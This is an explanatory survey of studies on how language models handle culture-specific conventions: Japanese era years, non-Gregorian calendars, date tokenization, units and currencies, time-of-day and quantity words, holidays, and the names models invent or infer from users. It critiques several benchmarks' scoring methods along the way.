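Sasaki and colleagues tested eleven models on three tasks. Five of the models were built mainly for Japanese and four mainly for English. The other two, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, were among the leading general models at the time.

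| Task | Example | Japanese-centric models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 | English-centric models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a year | 1992 is Heisei 4 | Nearly perfect | From over 90% to much lower |
| Add ten years across a change of era | Heisei 27 to Reiwa 7 | Often weak, especially in early eras | Near zero or very low |
| Recall a birth year | The skater Mao Asada, born in Heisei 2 | Moderate, but better in Gregorian years | Poor in era years |

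For each change of era, the second task used 500 dates from the five years before it. One Japanese model, llm-jp-3-13b, scored 99 per cent on the change from Heisei to Reiwa and 82 per cent on the one from Showa to Heisei. All the Japanese-centric and English-centric models did badly on the two earlier changes, as did DeepSeek V3. A typical error was "Heisei 37". The better models could convert years almost perfectly, so they had the facts needed for the contract example but often failed to combine them.

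For the third task, the researchers took 300 Japanese people per era from the database Wikidata. Every model recalled their birth years better in Gregorian form. The prompts included three examples with era years, but models sometimes gave a Gregorian year anyway. Among the people whose era year a model got right, some Japanese models also gave the correct Gregorian year for over 80 per cent, but others did so for only about half. A model that stored one year and converted it should get both right, so the models in the second group had probably learned some era years separately.

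Only llm-jp-3-13b had public training text, so the researchers counted how often each era's years appeared in it. The model's accuracy at adding ten years correlated at 0.996 with the frequency of the later era's years, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only four eras. Accuracy was higher for recent eras, so anything else that favours recent dates would fit almost as well. The correlation with the frequency of the earlier era's years was only 0.51, which could easily be chance. A second correlation, for birth years, was 0.94 but narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Frequency is a plausible but unproven cause, and a later section looks at it more generally.

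Japanese people also use Gregorian years all the time, and a reader in Osaka would find "1990" a normal answer if they asked when Asada was born. The failure matters when a form requires the era year, or when a search for documents from "the last ten years" spans the Heisei and Reiwa eras.

### Converting between calendars

*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested conversion more broadly, using the six calendars in the table above. The researchers, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, tested conversion between the Gregorian calendar and each of the other five, in both directions. A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date a few days or weeks later in the other. Other questions ask when a festival will fall, up to five years away. The researchers generated 1,780 questions for each of 21 dates, 1 July of every fifth year from 1960 to 2060, for a total of 37,380.

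Six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, averaged 34.5 per cent accuracy, and accuracy fell sharply for future dates. The rules of most of these calendars are no harder to apply to 2050 than to 1990, so the drop suggests that the models relied partly on pairs of dates memorised in training.

All six models also did better when converting from the Gregorian calendar than towards it, by 4 to 17 percentage points. Miao and colleagues suspect that this is because web pages usually start from a Gregorian date. But going by the test's templates, festival questions make up 64 per cent of the conversions from Gregorian dates and 41 per cent of those towards them, and four of the six models did better on festival questions. That imbalance probably explains a few points of the gap but not the larger differences.

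A more serious flaw is that the yes-or-no questions, which ask whether a given date is right, always have the answer "yes". These questions make up half the test, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 50 per cent overall, well above the six models' average. The researchers report that models scored 18.9 percentage points higher on these questions than on those that asked for a date. Together with the overall average, this implies scores of about 44 per cent on the yes-or-no questions and 25 per cent on the others. The models therefore rejected the correct date more often than they accepted it, presumably because they had worked out a different one. The 25 per cent score better measures how well they could convert dates.

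More computation helped. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 59.3 per cent, while GPT-4o with web search got 43.7. The best result, 95.31 per cent, came from having GPT-4o write a short program that called a calendar-conversion function, then answer from the output. This score shows that GPT-4o nearly always understood the question but struggled with the calculation. It doesn't show that the conversions were right, because the same function had produced the answer key.

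All these models now have successors, and nobody appears to have published SPAN scores for the leading models of late 2026. o1 outscored the others, which suggests that later reasoning models would do considerably better even without tools. An assistant that can run code has little reason to convert a date without it.

### How a tokenizer splits a date

A model doesn't receive a date as a day, a month and a year. A program called a *tokenizer* first cuts the text into pieces, or tokens, largely according to which strings of characters were common in a sample of text. The cuts often fall in odd places. Bhatia and colleagues, in *Date Fragments*, compared how tokenizers split 10271606, which is 27 October 1606 written month first without separators:

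| Tokenizer | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Ideal split | 10, 27, 1606 |
| OLMo | 10, 27, 16, 06 |
| Llama 3 and GPT-4o | 102, 716, 06 |
| Qwen and Gemma | One piece per digit |

The 2026 study, whose benchmark is called MultiTempBench, scores the damage with this formula:

F = 0.2S + 0.2D + 0.1ΔN + 0.5θ

S is 1 if the tokenizer breaks up a day, month or year, and D is 1 if it loses a separator such as a slash. ΔN is the number of extra pieces compared with the ideal split. θ is one minus the cosine similarity between the tokenizer's pieces and those of the ideal split, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The researchers fitted the weights to the judgments of five computer science students, who rated how badly 100 dates were split.

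For example, Llama 3 splits 10271606 into 102, 716 and 06. This breaks up the date's components, so S is 1. The string has no separators to lose, so D is 0, and the split has three pieces, like the ideal one, so ΔN is 0. None of the pieces occur in the ideal split, so θ is 1. The result is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The original version of the formula, in *Date Fragments*, had smaller weights and gave 0.4 for the same split.

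MultiTempBench contains 750 questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, each in five languages and four date formats, for 15,000 in all. Bhatia and colleagues tested 20 models on it and found that the effect of fragmentation depended heavily on the language. In date arithmetic, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy across models was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. Models may see enough split dates in English to learn to put them back together. *Date Fragments* had reported signs of this reassembly inside several models, at an earlier stage of processing in larger ones.

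In English, German and Chinese, how neatly a model's internal activations arranged the years along a straight line predicted accuracy better than fragmentation did. These findings are correlational, and the researchers class only two of the languages, Hausa and Arabic, as low-resource. Fragmentation also concerns whether a model can work with a date, which is separate from the convention it assumes. Even if a tokenizer split 03/04/2026 perfectly, the model would still have to guess whether the month was March or April.

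GPT-4o's results on MultiTempBench are puzzling because it scored only 54.3 per cent in English, compared with 71.3 per cent in Arabic and 70 per cent in German. Most of the open models did better in English than in Arabic, sometimes by a wide margin. Phi-4 Mini, for example, scored 66.3 per cent in English and 39.7 per cent in Arabic.

The day-first English format might explain part of the 17-point gap. If GPT-4o read 03/07/2023 as 7 March in English but as 3 July in Arabic, where month-first dates are rare, its English score would be lower. But only one of the four English formats uses slashes, and only about 36 per cent of the days in a year are ambiguous. If dates are spread evenly over the year, this could affect about 9 per cent of the English questions. Date order could therefore explain at most about half of the gap, and probably much less because the judge accepts either reading.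 Comparing GPT-4o's errors on slash dates up to the 12th of the month with those on later dates would show how much.

The benchmark also has a questionable default for Chinese. It uses DD/MM/YYYY for numeric dates, although Chinese dates normally put the year first, then the month and the day.

### What a conversion tool cannot settle

A calendar conversion function won't correct a date that the model has misread. If 03/04/2026 means 3 April but a model reads it as 4 March, the function will return the Persian date for 4 March. Years can be ambiguous too. The year 1405 began in March 2026 in the Persian calendar, but it fell in 1984 and 1985 in the Islamic calendar.

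The meaning of an old date also depends on where it was recorded. *DateLogicQA* includes a question about which of four famous people died on 23041616, and either Miguel de Cervantes or William Shakespeare counts as correct. GPT-4o chose Cervantes and GPT-4 Turbo chose Shakespeare. By tradition, both died on 23 April 1616, but Spain had already adopted the Gregorian calendar and England had not, so the day Shakespeare died was 3 May in Spain. Making this ten-day correction requires knowing which country's calendar the date came from.

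Some Islamic dates can't be known for certain in advance. In many countries a month begins when observers see the new crescent moon, so cloud or a disagreement between authorities can shift a festival by a day. Other calendars, including Umm al-Qura, the Saudi civil calendar, use months calculated ahead of time. Software can reproduce these calculations but can't predict what a local committee will announce.

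*Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant from Qatar that answers questions about Islam in Arabic and English. A classifier assigns each question to a category, which determines the tool that handles it. The calendar tool gives today's Hijri date, converts dates to and from the Hijri calendar, and provides the dates of more than 20 events. It uses the Umm al-Qura calendar and warns that the actual date depends on local moon sighting. The classifier chose the right category for 90.1 per cent of about 700 real user questions.

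The same system needs defaults even though it calculates carefully. Prayer times depend on the user's location and on how far below the horizon the sun must be at dawn, which is 18 degrees under the Muslim World League's method and 15 under that of the Islamic Society of North America. The assistant uses the Muslim World League's method unless another applies. If it can't work out where the user is, it gives the times for Doha, with a disclaimer. This cultural default isn't American, and the disclaimer lets a user in Jakarta see that the times are for the wrong city.

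Most tests of date reasoning still cover only the Gregorian calendar. The CivilTime-Bench paper lists its Gregorian assumptions among its limitations and proposes other calendars as future work. The paper comes from the universities of Isfahan and Tehran in Iran, where the official calendar is the Persian one, and from Oxford. Researchers can evidently treat the Gregorian calendar as the default even when their own country officially uses another.

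## Units of measurement and currency

A measurement usually comes with its unit, so it is less likely to be misread than a date like 03/04/2026. A cook with a Celsius oven who reads "roast at 400 °F" can see that the figure needs converting. The risk is greater when a user asks the model to convert the unit, because a wrong result may look normal.

### Which unit a model picks

*On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park et al., 2025) studied how seven open-weight models from 2024, all from the Llama, Qwen and Aya families, choose units and convert between them. The questions, written in English, covered the GDP per person of 148 countries, food prices in the United States and 76 other countries, and distances between cities in five countries. The first questions did not specify a unit.

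The models gave GDP in US dollars 80 per cent of the time and in the country's own currency 17 per cent of the time. They always priced American food by the pound and all other food by the kilogram. They always used kilometres for distances between German, Russian, Chinese and Japanese cities. They used miles for distances between American cities in 73 per cent of answers and kilometres in the rest.

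The 80 per cent may not reflect an American default, because economists all over the world compare GDP in dollars, as does the World Bank, which supplied the figures for the answer key. For weights and distances, the models departed from local practice only for American cities, where they moved towards the metric system.

Every question named a country, so these results show which unit a model associates with a subject, not which unit it assumes the user wants. Someone in Lyon who asks how far Chicago is from Denver will probably get miles, and an American who asks how far Berlin is from Hamburg will get kilometres. A model that adapted to its user would give the person in Lyon kilometres and the American miles.

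### Asking for a different unit

Bui and colleagues then requested each fact in a particular unit and told the models to reply with only a number. They scored the replies like this:

Score = 100 × (1 − average of min(|answer − truth| / truth, 1))

Suppose a country's GDP per person is $50,000 and the model answers $38,000. The answer is 24 per cent off, so it scores 76. An answer of $500,000 is 900 per cent off, but the formula caps the error at 100 per cent, so it scores zero. The two scores average 38.

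These are the average scores of the seven models:

| Fact | Usual unit | Score | Requested instead | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | US dollar | 62.5 | Euro | 53.1 |
| | | | The country's own currency | 38.7 |
| | | | Sudanese pound | 0.9 |
| Food prices outside the US | Kilogram | 41.8 | Pound | 25.5 |
| Food prices in the US | Pound | 66.2 | Kilogram | 56.8 |
| Distances outside the US | Kilometre | 63.8 | Mile | 54.9 |
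| Distances in the US | Mile | 78.6 | Kilometre | 77.7 |

The usual unit gave the best score in 28 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset, with a statistically significant lead in 22 of them. Writing the prompt in the user's language didn't solve the problem. When the researchers asked three of the models in Korean, answers in won still scored 27 to 38 points lower than answers in dollars. In Turkish, answers in lira scored 42 to 57 points lower.

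However, the cap makes the score lopsided. If a user asks for the price of a pound of rice and the model gives the price of a kilogram, the answer is 2.2 times the correct price and scores zero. The opposite mistake gives an answer that is 55 per cent too low and scores 45. This may partly explain why food scores fell by 16 points outside the United States but by only nine inside it.

Some of the requested units were also unrealistic. The researchers asked for distances between cities in *ken*, a Japanese unit of about 1.8 metres that builders use, and the models scored about 1. Berlin is roughly 140,000 ken from Hamburg, but nobody would ask for that distance in ken. The results for the pound, the kilogram and the currencies better indicate what real users would experience.

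### Rich and poor currencies

The three largest models scored 43 on average with the currencies of high-income countries. Bui and colleagues describe this as 34 per cent better than with those of low-income countries. They presumably mean 34 points, which would put the score for low-income countries at about 9. If the score were 34 per cent better in relative terms, the low-income score would be 32, which is hard to reconcile with these models' average of about 21 for all currencies other than the dollar.

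The gap is large, but the scoring probably exaggerates it. If a model gives a country's correct GDP in dollars when asked for it in another currency, its score depends on the exchange rate. In 2021, the year of the data, a dollar was worth about 0.85 euros or 300 Sudanese pounds. The dollar figure would therefore score 82 as an answer in euros but 0.3 as an answer in Sudanese pounds.

The six best-scoring foreign currencies listed in the paper are the euro, the British pound and the Australian, Canadian, Singapore and New Zealand dollars. All six traded at between about 0.7 and 1.4 to the US dollar, so a model could score fairly well on them without converting anything. Many poor countries' currencies trade at hundreds or thousands to the dollar. A fairer test would compare currencies of similar value, such as the South Korean won and the Rwandan franc, which both traded at roughly 1,000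 to the dollar.

### What conversion costs

To give Germany's GDP per person in Eritrean nakfa, a model has to recall the figure in another currency, such as US dollars, recall the exchange rate and multiply. At about 15 nakfa to the dollar, $50,000 becomes 750,000 nakfa. A model that may reply only with a number has to do all this without writing out the steps.

Models seem to take shortcuts when they compare quantities with units. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested whether Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models could identify the larger of two quantities, sometimes with one in metric units and the other in imperial. The study attributes their answers to separate rules of thumb for numbers and for units.

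In the study by Bui and colleagues, the three largest models scored 72 per cent lower in other currencies than in dollars when they answered without writing out the steps. The difference disappeared when the prompt asked for a short explanation first. These models had therefore learned both the GDP figures and the exchange rates, and had failed only to combine them. The four smaller models also improved, but still scored 44 per cent lower in other currencies than in dollars. When the models wrote out a currency conversion, they started from US dollars 91 per cent of the time.

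The longer replies cost more because companies that sell access to models charge by the amount of text. Getting an answer in another currency this way cost 302 per cent more than getting a bare number. For weights and distances, the increase was around 200 per cent. Bui and colleagues argue that people in poor countries therefore pay extra, because their currencies are the ones that need converting.

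That argument is right about who needs the extra steps, but it overstates the difference in cost. An explained answer in dollars would also cost more than a bare number, so some of the 302 per cent comes from giving any explanation at all. Many newer models reason before they answer in any currency, so users who want dollars now pay for reasoning too. The sums are a fraction of a cent per answer, though they could add up for a company that sends millions of requests. A currency tool would be cheaper, and it would be more reliable because exchange rates change after training ends.

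Errors in written steps can also go unnoticed. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted false unit conversions into models' reasoning, which lowered accuracy by about 9 per cent on average. GPT-4o mini accepted one false value, converted it again and gave a final answer of 9,600 seconds. Models caught and corrected arithmetic errors more often than false conversions. According to the study, many of its questions didn't specify a unit for the answer, so the 9 per cent is only approximate.

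### Knowing the user's country but using the wrong unit

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests whether a model adapts its units to the user, a question Bui and colleagues had left out. Its dataset, CAPRI, contains 4,992 short conversations in English between a user and a chatbot. The users come from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 3,672 of the conversations, the user ends by asking for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. In the rest, the user asks about the time of day or a quantity.

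Each question refers to an image, such as a photograph of a thermometer marked in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, because a written description would have to mention one of the units and so give the model a hint. The model must reply with a number and a unit, but only the unit counts towards the score.

Every conversation comes in six versions, with increasingly strong cultural cues. For a French user with a question about a thermometer, they look like this:

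| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Null | Only the image and the question |
| Neutral | The whole conversation, with neutral phrases in place of cues |
| One cue | The conversation up to the user's name, Antoine, then the question |
| Two cues | The conversation up to a phone number, 06 12 34 56 78, then the question |
| Full implicit | The whole conversation, with both cues |
| Full explicit | The neutral conversation plus "I am from France" |

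The researchers gave each model two separate tasks, naming the user's country and answering the user's question. In an ideal reply, the two fit together like this:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | conversation, country) × P(country | conversation)

The sum covers all the countries the user might come from. If the cues suggest a 90 per cent chance that the user is from France and a 10 per cent chance that they are from the United States, the model should use Celsius about 90 per cent of the time.

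With one cue, the models' correct guesses of the country rose from near zero to about 80 per cent, and with two they were almost perfect. Use of the right unit started at 30 to 60 per cent, because a model can often guess it without knowing the country, and rose much more slowly. Even with both cues, the models used the right unit less often than they identified the country, although the prompt included an instruction to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. Stating the country outright narrowed the gap for every model family except Llama.

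People don't always choose the right unit either. When the researchers asked annotators to play the chatbot, those who had lived in the user's country used the right unit 91 per cent of the time. When the user was American, annotators from the other nine countries were right only 75 per cent of the time. Both figures somewhat overstate people's accuracy, because the researchers had removed annotators who misunderstood the task or got most answers wrong.

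Reasoning improved the models' results, most of all when the prompt told them to work out the user's background first. With that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the larger Qwen and Gemma models used the right unit almost as often as they named the right country, but the smaller models still had a considerable gap between the two.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. Miao and colleagues searched it for an explicit link between the user's country and the chosen unit, such as "the user is from China, so the unit should be km/h". Such a link appeared in 3 per cent of replies from the smallest Gemma model, 37 per cent from the middle one and 93 per cent from the largest. The search covered only set phrases, so the true rates are probably higher. None of the tested models was among the strongest of 2026, which may well need less prompting.

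### American guesses and metric answers

The null version, which has no cues, shows what the models assume. When the researchers asked for the user's country, the models most often replied that it was unknown. When they did name a country, it was most often the United States. Qwen3-VL 32B named it 94 per cent of the time, while the smaller Qwen model declined to guess.

The models mostly used metric units, although the formula above predicts Fahrenheit, miles and square feet from a model this confident that its user is American. But Gemini always gave prices in dollars, and the other models did much the same.

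The models therefore followed American conventions in some cases but not others. They seem to have learned each default separately, and a single reply could easily combine a room size in square metres with a price in dollars. Reports of a general American default leave out this variation. In LocQA too, Mor-Lan and colleagues measured a bias towards US answers that was much stronger for some subjects than for others.

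The dollar prices are also better evidence of an American default than the dollar GDP figures, because a French economist may well quote France's GDP in dollars, but a French shop doesn't price its chairs in them. Translating the price conversations into Korean, French and Portuguese didn't fully correct the default. Qwen3-VL 32B easily identified the country, but still gave prices in dollars 29 per cent of the time without other cues and 5 per cent of the time with both other cues.

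The description of models as "mostly metric" also needs qualification. A model that always used metric units and gave prices in dollars would get about 74 per cent of CAPRI's unit questions right, because most of the ten countries are metric. Without cues, the models scored only 30 to 60 per cent, so some must have used imperial units fairly often or given units that the scoring program didn't recognise.

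How often units appear in web text only partly explains why models default to metric. Miao and colleagues searched a large collection of web text and found that metric units made up about 60 per cent of mentions for distance and temperature and about half for size, but imperial units made up about 70 per cent for speed. The counts match the dollar results better, since "USD" appeared 113 million times, about twice as often as the other tested currencies combined.

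### Countries that mix systems

A Briton may drive 30 miles to buy 500 grams of beef and a pint of beer. The British government's guidance page *Weights and measures* tells shops in England, Scotland and Wales to sell goods in metric units, with exceptions for draught beer and cider, milk in returnable containers, and precious metals, which dealers can sell by the troy ounce. Another government page, *Packaged goods*, says that labels can show imperial units beside the metric ones and that customers can ask for imperial quantities. Miles are compulsory on the roads, and UKMA, a group that campaigns for metric units, describes the UK as the only major country whose road-sign rules have no metric option for distance and speed.

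Even for a user identified as British, a model can't apply one system of units throughout. The right unit depends on what the user is measuring and sometimes on who is asking, since older and younger people may have different habits. CAPRI counts miles per hour, Celsius and pounds sterling as correct for British users. It doesn't score distances or room sizes for them because British usage varies too much.

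Officially metric countries can have a similar problem. Some of CAPRI's annotators gave room sizes in *pyeong*, a Korean unit of about 3.3 square metres, or in *jō*, a Japanese unit based on the size of a tatami mat, but none of the models did. Bui and colleagues note that Korean markets still sell meat by the *geun* (600 grams) and Chinese markets by the *jin* (500 grams). The models they tested never used either unit when free to choose. A price per kilogram is correct in Seoul and any shopper there would understand it, but butchers may list their prices by the *geun*.

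### Words for time and quantity

The hours people call "evening" also depend on local habits, and no official table defines them. Shwartz (2022), in *Good Night at 4 pm?!*, asked 349 online workers in the United States, India, Italy and Brazil when each part of the day begins and ends. They largely agreed about the morning but differed more about the afternoon and evening. On average, night began at 6:59 p.m. for the Americans, 6:22 for the Italians and 4:49 for the Indians. Some workers said their answer depended on the season.

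The Brazilian average was 3:16 p.m., which can't reflect ordinary usage. Shwartz points out that Portuguese has one word, *noite*, for evening and night, and that darkness falls quickly in the tropics, but neither fact would lead people to call mid-afternoon night. The averaging is a likelier cause. If five people answer 19:00 and a sixth answers 00:00, the simple average is 15:50.

Greetings on Twitter show similar differences. *Grounding the Semantics of Part-of-Day Nouns Worldwide using Twitter* (Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2018) found that people in Spain kept saying "good morning" until about 2 p.m., while people in the United States switched from "good afternoon" to "good evening" at around 4:30 p.m. A model can translate "tomorrow morning" correctly for a Spanish user and still leave the user and the person they are talking to expecting different hours.

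Quantity words vary less, except for "some". In *Cross-Linguistic Variation in the Meaning of Quantifiers*, Stateva, Stepanov and colleagues (2019) asked 108 speakers of English, French, German and Slovenian how well such words described various proportions. The languages agreed closely on "half", "most" and "almost all", and the three tested on "few" agreed on that too. But English speakers accepted "some" for anything from 3 to about 80 per cent of a group, while speakers of the other languages accepted their equivalents only up to just under half. If 100 of 150 guests have replied, an English speaker can say that "some" have, but *quelques* would probably mislead a French reader.

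CAPRI includes 1,320 conversations about words for times of day and quantities. The model is shown a clock and chooses between morning, noon, afternoon, evening and night, or is shown something like a basket of eggs and chooses between few, some, half, most and almost all. There are no correct answers, so Miao and colleagues measured how often the answers for two countries differed. Ten countries make 45 pairs, so if a model answers "evening" for one country and "night" for the other nine, nine pairs differ and the score is 20 per cent.

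Scores generally rose with more cues, but this doesn't show that the models had learned local usage. In one set of clock images, adding a single cue changed Gemini's answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, so the change had little to do with which country the cue came from.

The researchers also suggest that some models lean towards their developer's home country. When the user's country was stated, Qwen3-VL 32B, a Chinese model, changed its answers least often for China (1.5 per cent) and most often for the United States (3.8 per cent). With 132 conversations per country, those rates amount to two and five changed answers. Its rate for Israel was the same as for China, and Google's Gemma 4 31B also changed its answers less often for China than for the United States.

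## Holidays, names and social norms

When a model is asked to list festivals, name a character or give advice about manners, many different answers can be reasonable. One reply that mentions Thanksgiving is weak evidence of a cultural default, so researchers collect many replies to the same kind of request.

### Ten public holidays

In the best-known test of this kind, *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (October 2023) asked OpenAI's models to list ten public holidays, in English and in ten other languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. They made the same request for songs, books, films, celebrities, heroes, history and mountains. The models they tested are long obsolete.

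The researchers gave each list an *In-Culture Score* from 0 to 10, with one point for every item that belonged to the culture of the language used, according to Wikipedia. New Year's Day counted in all 11 languages. Thanksgiving counted only in English, because Wikipedia listed it as a national holiday in the United States, Canada, Grenada, Saint Lucia and Liberia.

ChatGPT's Chinese-language list contained New Year's Day, Valentine's Day, Women's Day, April Fool's Day, St Patrick's Day, Thanksgiving, Christmas, Halloween, Lunar New Year and Independence Day on 4 July. It left out China's National Day, on 1 October. The list scores two or three points under the rules above, depending on whether Women's Day counts, since women in China get only half a day off. The Arabic list included both Eids, but also Thanksgiving on the fourth Thursday of November, the American date.

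Across all eight subjects, ChatGPT averaged 7.3 in English and 1.4 in the other languages. GPT-4 scored 7.5 and 1.2, while the older text-davinci-003 scored 8.8 and 3.1. Most of the older model's lead over ChatGPT outside English came from Chinese (7.0 to 1.0) and Korean (5.9 to 0.6).

Only one of the eight subjects in these averages was holidays, though the averages are often quoted as if they were about holidays. The score also favours English, because it is an official language in dozens of countries. Under the rules, Diwali should count as an English-language holiday because Singapore and Trinidad and Tobago observe it, whereas a request in Japanese can earn points only for answers from Japan. A low score doesn't necessarily mean an American default, since a user who asks in Italian for ten mountains may be given Everest and K2 and be happy with them.

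The Chinese list is still hard to defend, but "American" doesn't fully describe it, because Valentine's Day, April Fool's Day and Halloween aren't public holidays in the United States. ChatGPT seems to have listed days that people write about a lot in English, whether or not they are public holidays.

Nobody appears to have repeated the list test on models from 2025 or 2026. LocQA did find a bias towards US answers to questions about holidays and the calendar, but none of those questions required a model to name a festival.

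*Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest recent evidence on festivals. The researchers asked models open questions in English about food, clothing, traditions and rituals. When the prompt gave no information about the user, the suggestions leaned most towards the United States, Türkiye, China and Italy, a more mixed default than the 2023 lists would suggest. The evidence is weak, because the average rates for the four open models were only about 1 to 2 per cent per country, and the AI judge that detected the leaning was wrong in 9 per cent of the cases that people checked.

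### The names that models invent

A sample letter or short story usually needs names that the user hasn't supplied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examined the names that 20 models choose. Each model received five pictograms, as an image or a list of words, and wrote a story in English, Spanish, French or German that used all five in order. The researchers then compared the characters' first names with official name registers.

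| Language | Most common names in the stories | Most common names in the register |
|---|---|---|
| English | Elara 18.0%, Tiber 12.3%, Leo 7.5% | Jacob 0.7%, Michael 0.6%, Ethan 0.6% |
| Spanish | Leo 9.2%, Elara 5.3%, Elias 5.0% | Maria 12.3%, Jose 5.5%, Juan 3.1% |
| French | Leo 16.6%, Elara 7.1%, Lea 6.6% | Leo 0.7%, Gabriel 0.7%, Raphael 0.6% |
| German | Elias 10.0%, Elara 8.4%, Lina 5.7% | Sophie 1.0%, Marie 1.0%, Charlotte 0.9% |

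These models wrote about characters named Elara, a name from Greek myth that hardly anyone has, whereas a model with an ordinary Anglo-American default would presumably write about Jacob and Emma. The five most common names in the stories included none of the five most common in the register for English, Spanish or German, and only one, Leo, for French.

The names are odder in some languages than in others. Four of the five most common names in the German stories (Elias, Lina, Lena and Leo) are among the 100 most popular in the Berlin register, so apart from the fifth, Elara, they sound fairly local. None of the top five names in the English stories is in the American register's top 100, but that register stops at 2008, and Leo and Elias have become much more popular since then. The Spanish register counts people of all ages, which favours older names such as Jose and Francisco. Tiber comes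 mostly from one model family, Google's Gemma.

Repetition is a separate problem from foreignness. Mozo Quesada and colleagues measure it with what they call the Slop Ratio, the probability that two characters picked at random share a name:

SR = Σ c(c − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of named characters, c is the number who have a particular name, and the sum covers all the names. If four of ten characters are called Elara, two are called Leo and the other four each have a different name, the result is (12 + 2) / 90, or about 0.16. The average across models was 0.073, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest result, at 0.188. For American babies born in 2008, the result must be below 0.007 because no name accounted for more than 0.7 per cent of them. But real people's names can also be concentrated. Maria's share of the Spanish register is larger than Leo's share of the Spanish stories.

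The stories sounded less local when the researchers told each model not to use the 20 names it used most. The share of English characters whose names appeared anywhere in the American register fell from 52 to 20 per cent, and the equivalent share in German fell from 43 to 9 per cent. Gemma, for example, began naming characters Hemlock. The researchers got better results by having the model propose several sets of names and rejecting those it had overused. This cut the average Slop Ratio to 0.004 and kept the share of registered names close to the original level, but the most common names in English were Elowen and Kaelen.

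*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* by Hamilton and Mimno traces one of these names to a model's training stories, as the next section discusses. The study by Mozo Quesada and colleagues covers four languages, all European, so it doesn't show whether Elara also appears in stories written in Hindi or Japanese.

### Stories with and without a nationality

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), Rettberg and Wigers had OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, 11,800 in all. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed each time. Most of the stories had the same plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that its people have lost touch with their traditions, and puts things right by organising a community event.

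Trains are a common symbol in the American stories, usually of a livelier past, and 23 of the 50 titles begin with "The Last Train". In one of the stories for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones relearn traditional dances at a festival. The Norwegian stories add fjords and forest spirits, and 20 of them are called "The Whispering Pines". Rettberg and Wigers point out that Norway's best-known folk tales are almost the opposite, since their hero, Askeladden, leaves home to seek his fortune and never looks back.

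The researchers compare the plot to that of Hallmark films, sentimental American television movies in which a woman often returns to her hometown. The resemblance is real, but the prompt may be partly responsible, a possibility the researchers raise themselves. Asking for "a Norwegian story" invites the writer to make the story conspicuously Norwegian, and a human given the same instruction might well write about a village and its heritage.

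The researchers also generated 50 stories without specifying a nationality, to see the model's default. The paper doesn't compare these stories with the American set, although doing so would help show whether the default is American. The stories and their main characters' names are public, so someone else could make the comparison.

*Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a story-writing app from Google DeepMind that 25 writers tried in three-hour sessions. Several deliberately left characters undescribed. One found that the characters "were white and middle class" anyway, another noted "Caucasian western culture names", and another said that the model leaned towards making the character a white man in his forties. When a comedian with roots in Kazakhstan asked for a Muslim character, the app supplied a generic Muslim name and changed nothing else.

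These impressions come from a few people and concern Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the app no longer uses. They don't contradict the findings about Elara and Elias. Such names are rare in the American register, but many readers would probably find them vaguely European, and a character called Elias Thorne is unlikely to make anyone think of Lagos or Seoul.

### What a user's name suggests

Names also reach a model through the user, in an email to polish, a CV to review or a product's stored notes about the user. Pawar and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which the user's name was the most common item ChatGPT had stored.

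Their own experiment used 900 first names, 30 from each of 30 countries. The prompt began "My name is" and a name, then asked for help with a question that had nothing to do with nationality. An AI judge checked whether the top suggestion came from the country associated with the name. The researchers then subtracted the rate at which the model favoured that country without any name:

Added bias = rate with the name − rate without the name

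The effect was modest on average. The rate rose from 0.001 to 0.05 in questions about clothing and from 0.061 to 0.098 in questions about traditions. The effect was much stronger for some countries, including Japan, Korea, India and the United States, where the added bias reached 0.2 to 0.35. For Switzerland, Canada and Sweden it was sometimes negative, so a Swedish name could make Swedish suggestions less likely. Models may also identify where a name comes from without adjusting their answers to it, as the CAPRI test showed for units of measurement.

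Many names belong to several countries, and the models favoured some of those countries heavily:

| Name | Bias towards each country |
|---|---|
| Maria | Mexico 11.5%, US 9.1%, Italy 9.0%, Spain 4.7%, Brazil 3.0%, Portugal 0.8% |
| Ali | Türkiye 7.3%, Iran 4.7%, Morocco 3.5%, Egypt 2.2% |
| Jun | Japan 19.5%, China 10.1%, Philippines 2.8% |
| Isabelle | France 5.1%, Switzerland 1.1% |

Pawar and colleagues call this flattening, because users from the less favoured countries get suggestions meant for someone else. Population explains only some of the pattern, as with Isabelle. Mexico is favoured over Brazil for Maria, even though Brazil has far more people and Maria is its most common woman's name. Türkiye is favoured over Egypt, which also has more people. The amount of text about each country's food and customs, especially in English, might explain the pattern better.

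A model can guess the origin of a name correctly and still be wrong about the person. A woman called Maryam who grew up in Leeds may want help with a Sunday roast. People also worry that their names will lead to unfair treatment. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) cites a survey of Muslims who expected their names to be among the main reasons a model might treat them unfairly, and another in which 19 per cent of job applicants had altered their names over concerns about discrimination. These worries have some basis. *Name of Thrones*, a study of how models rank students, found that a Western first name raised the status the models gave to East and Southeast Asian students, particularly girls.

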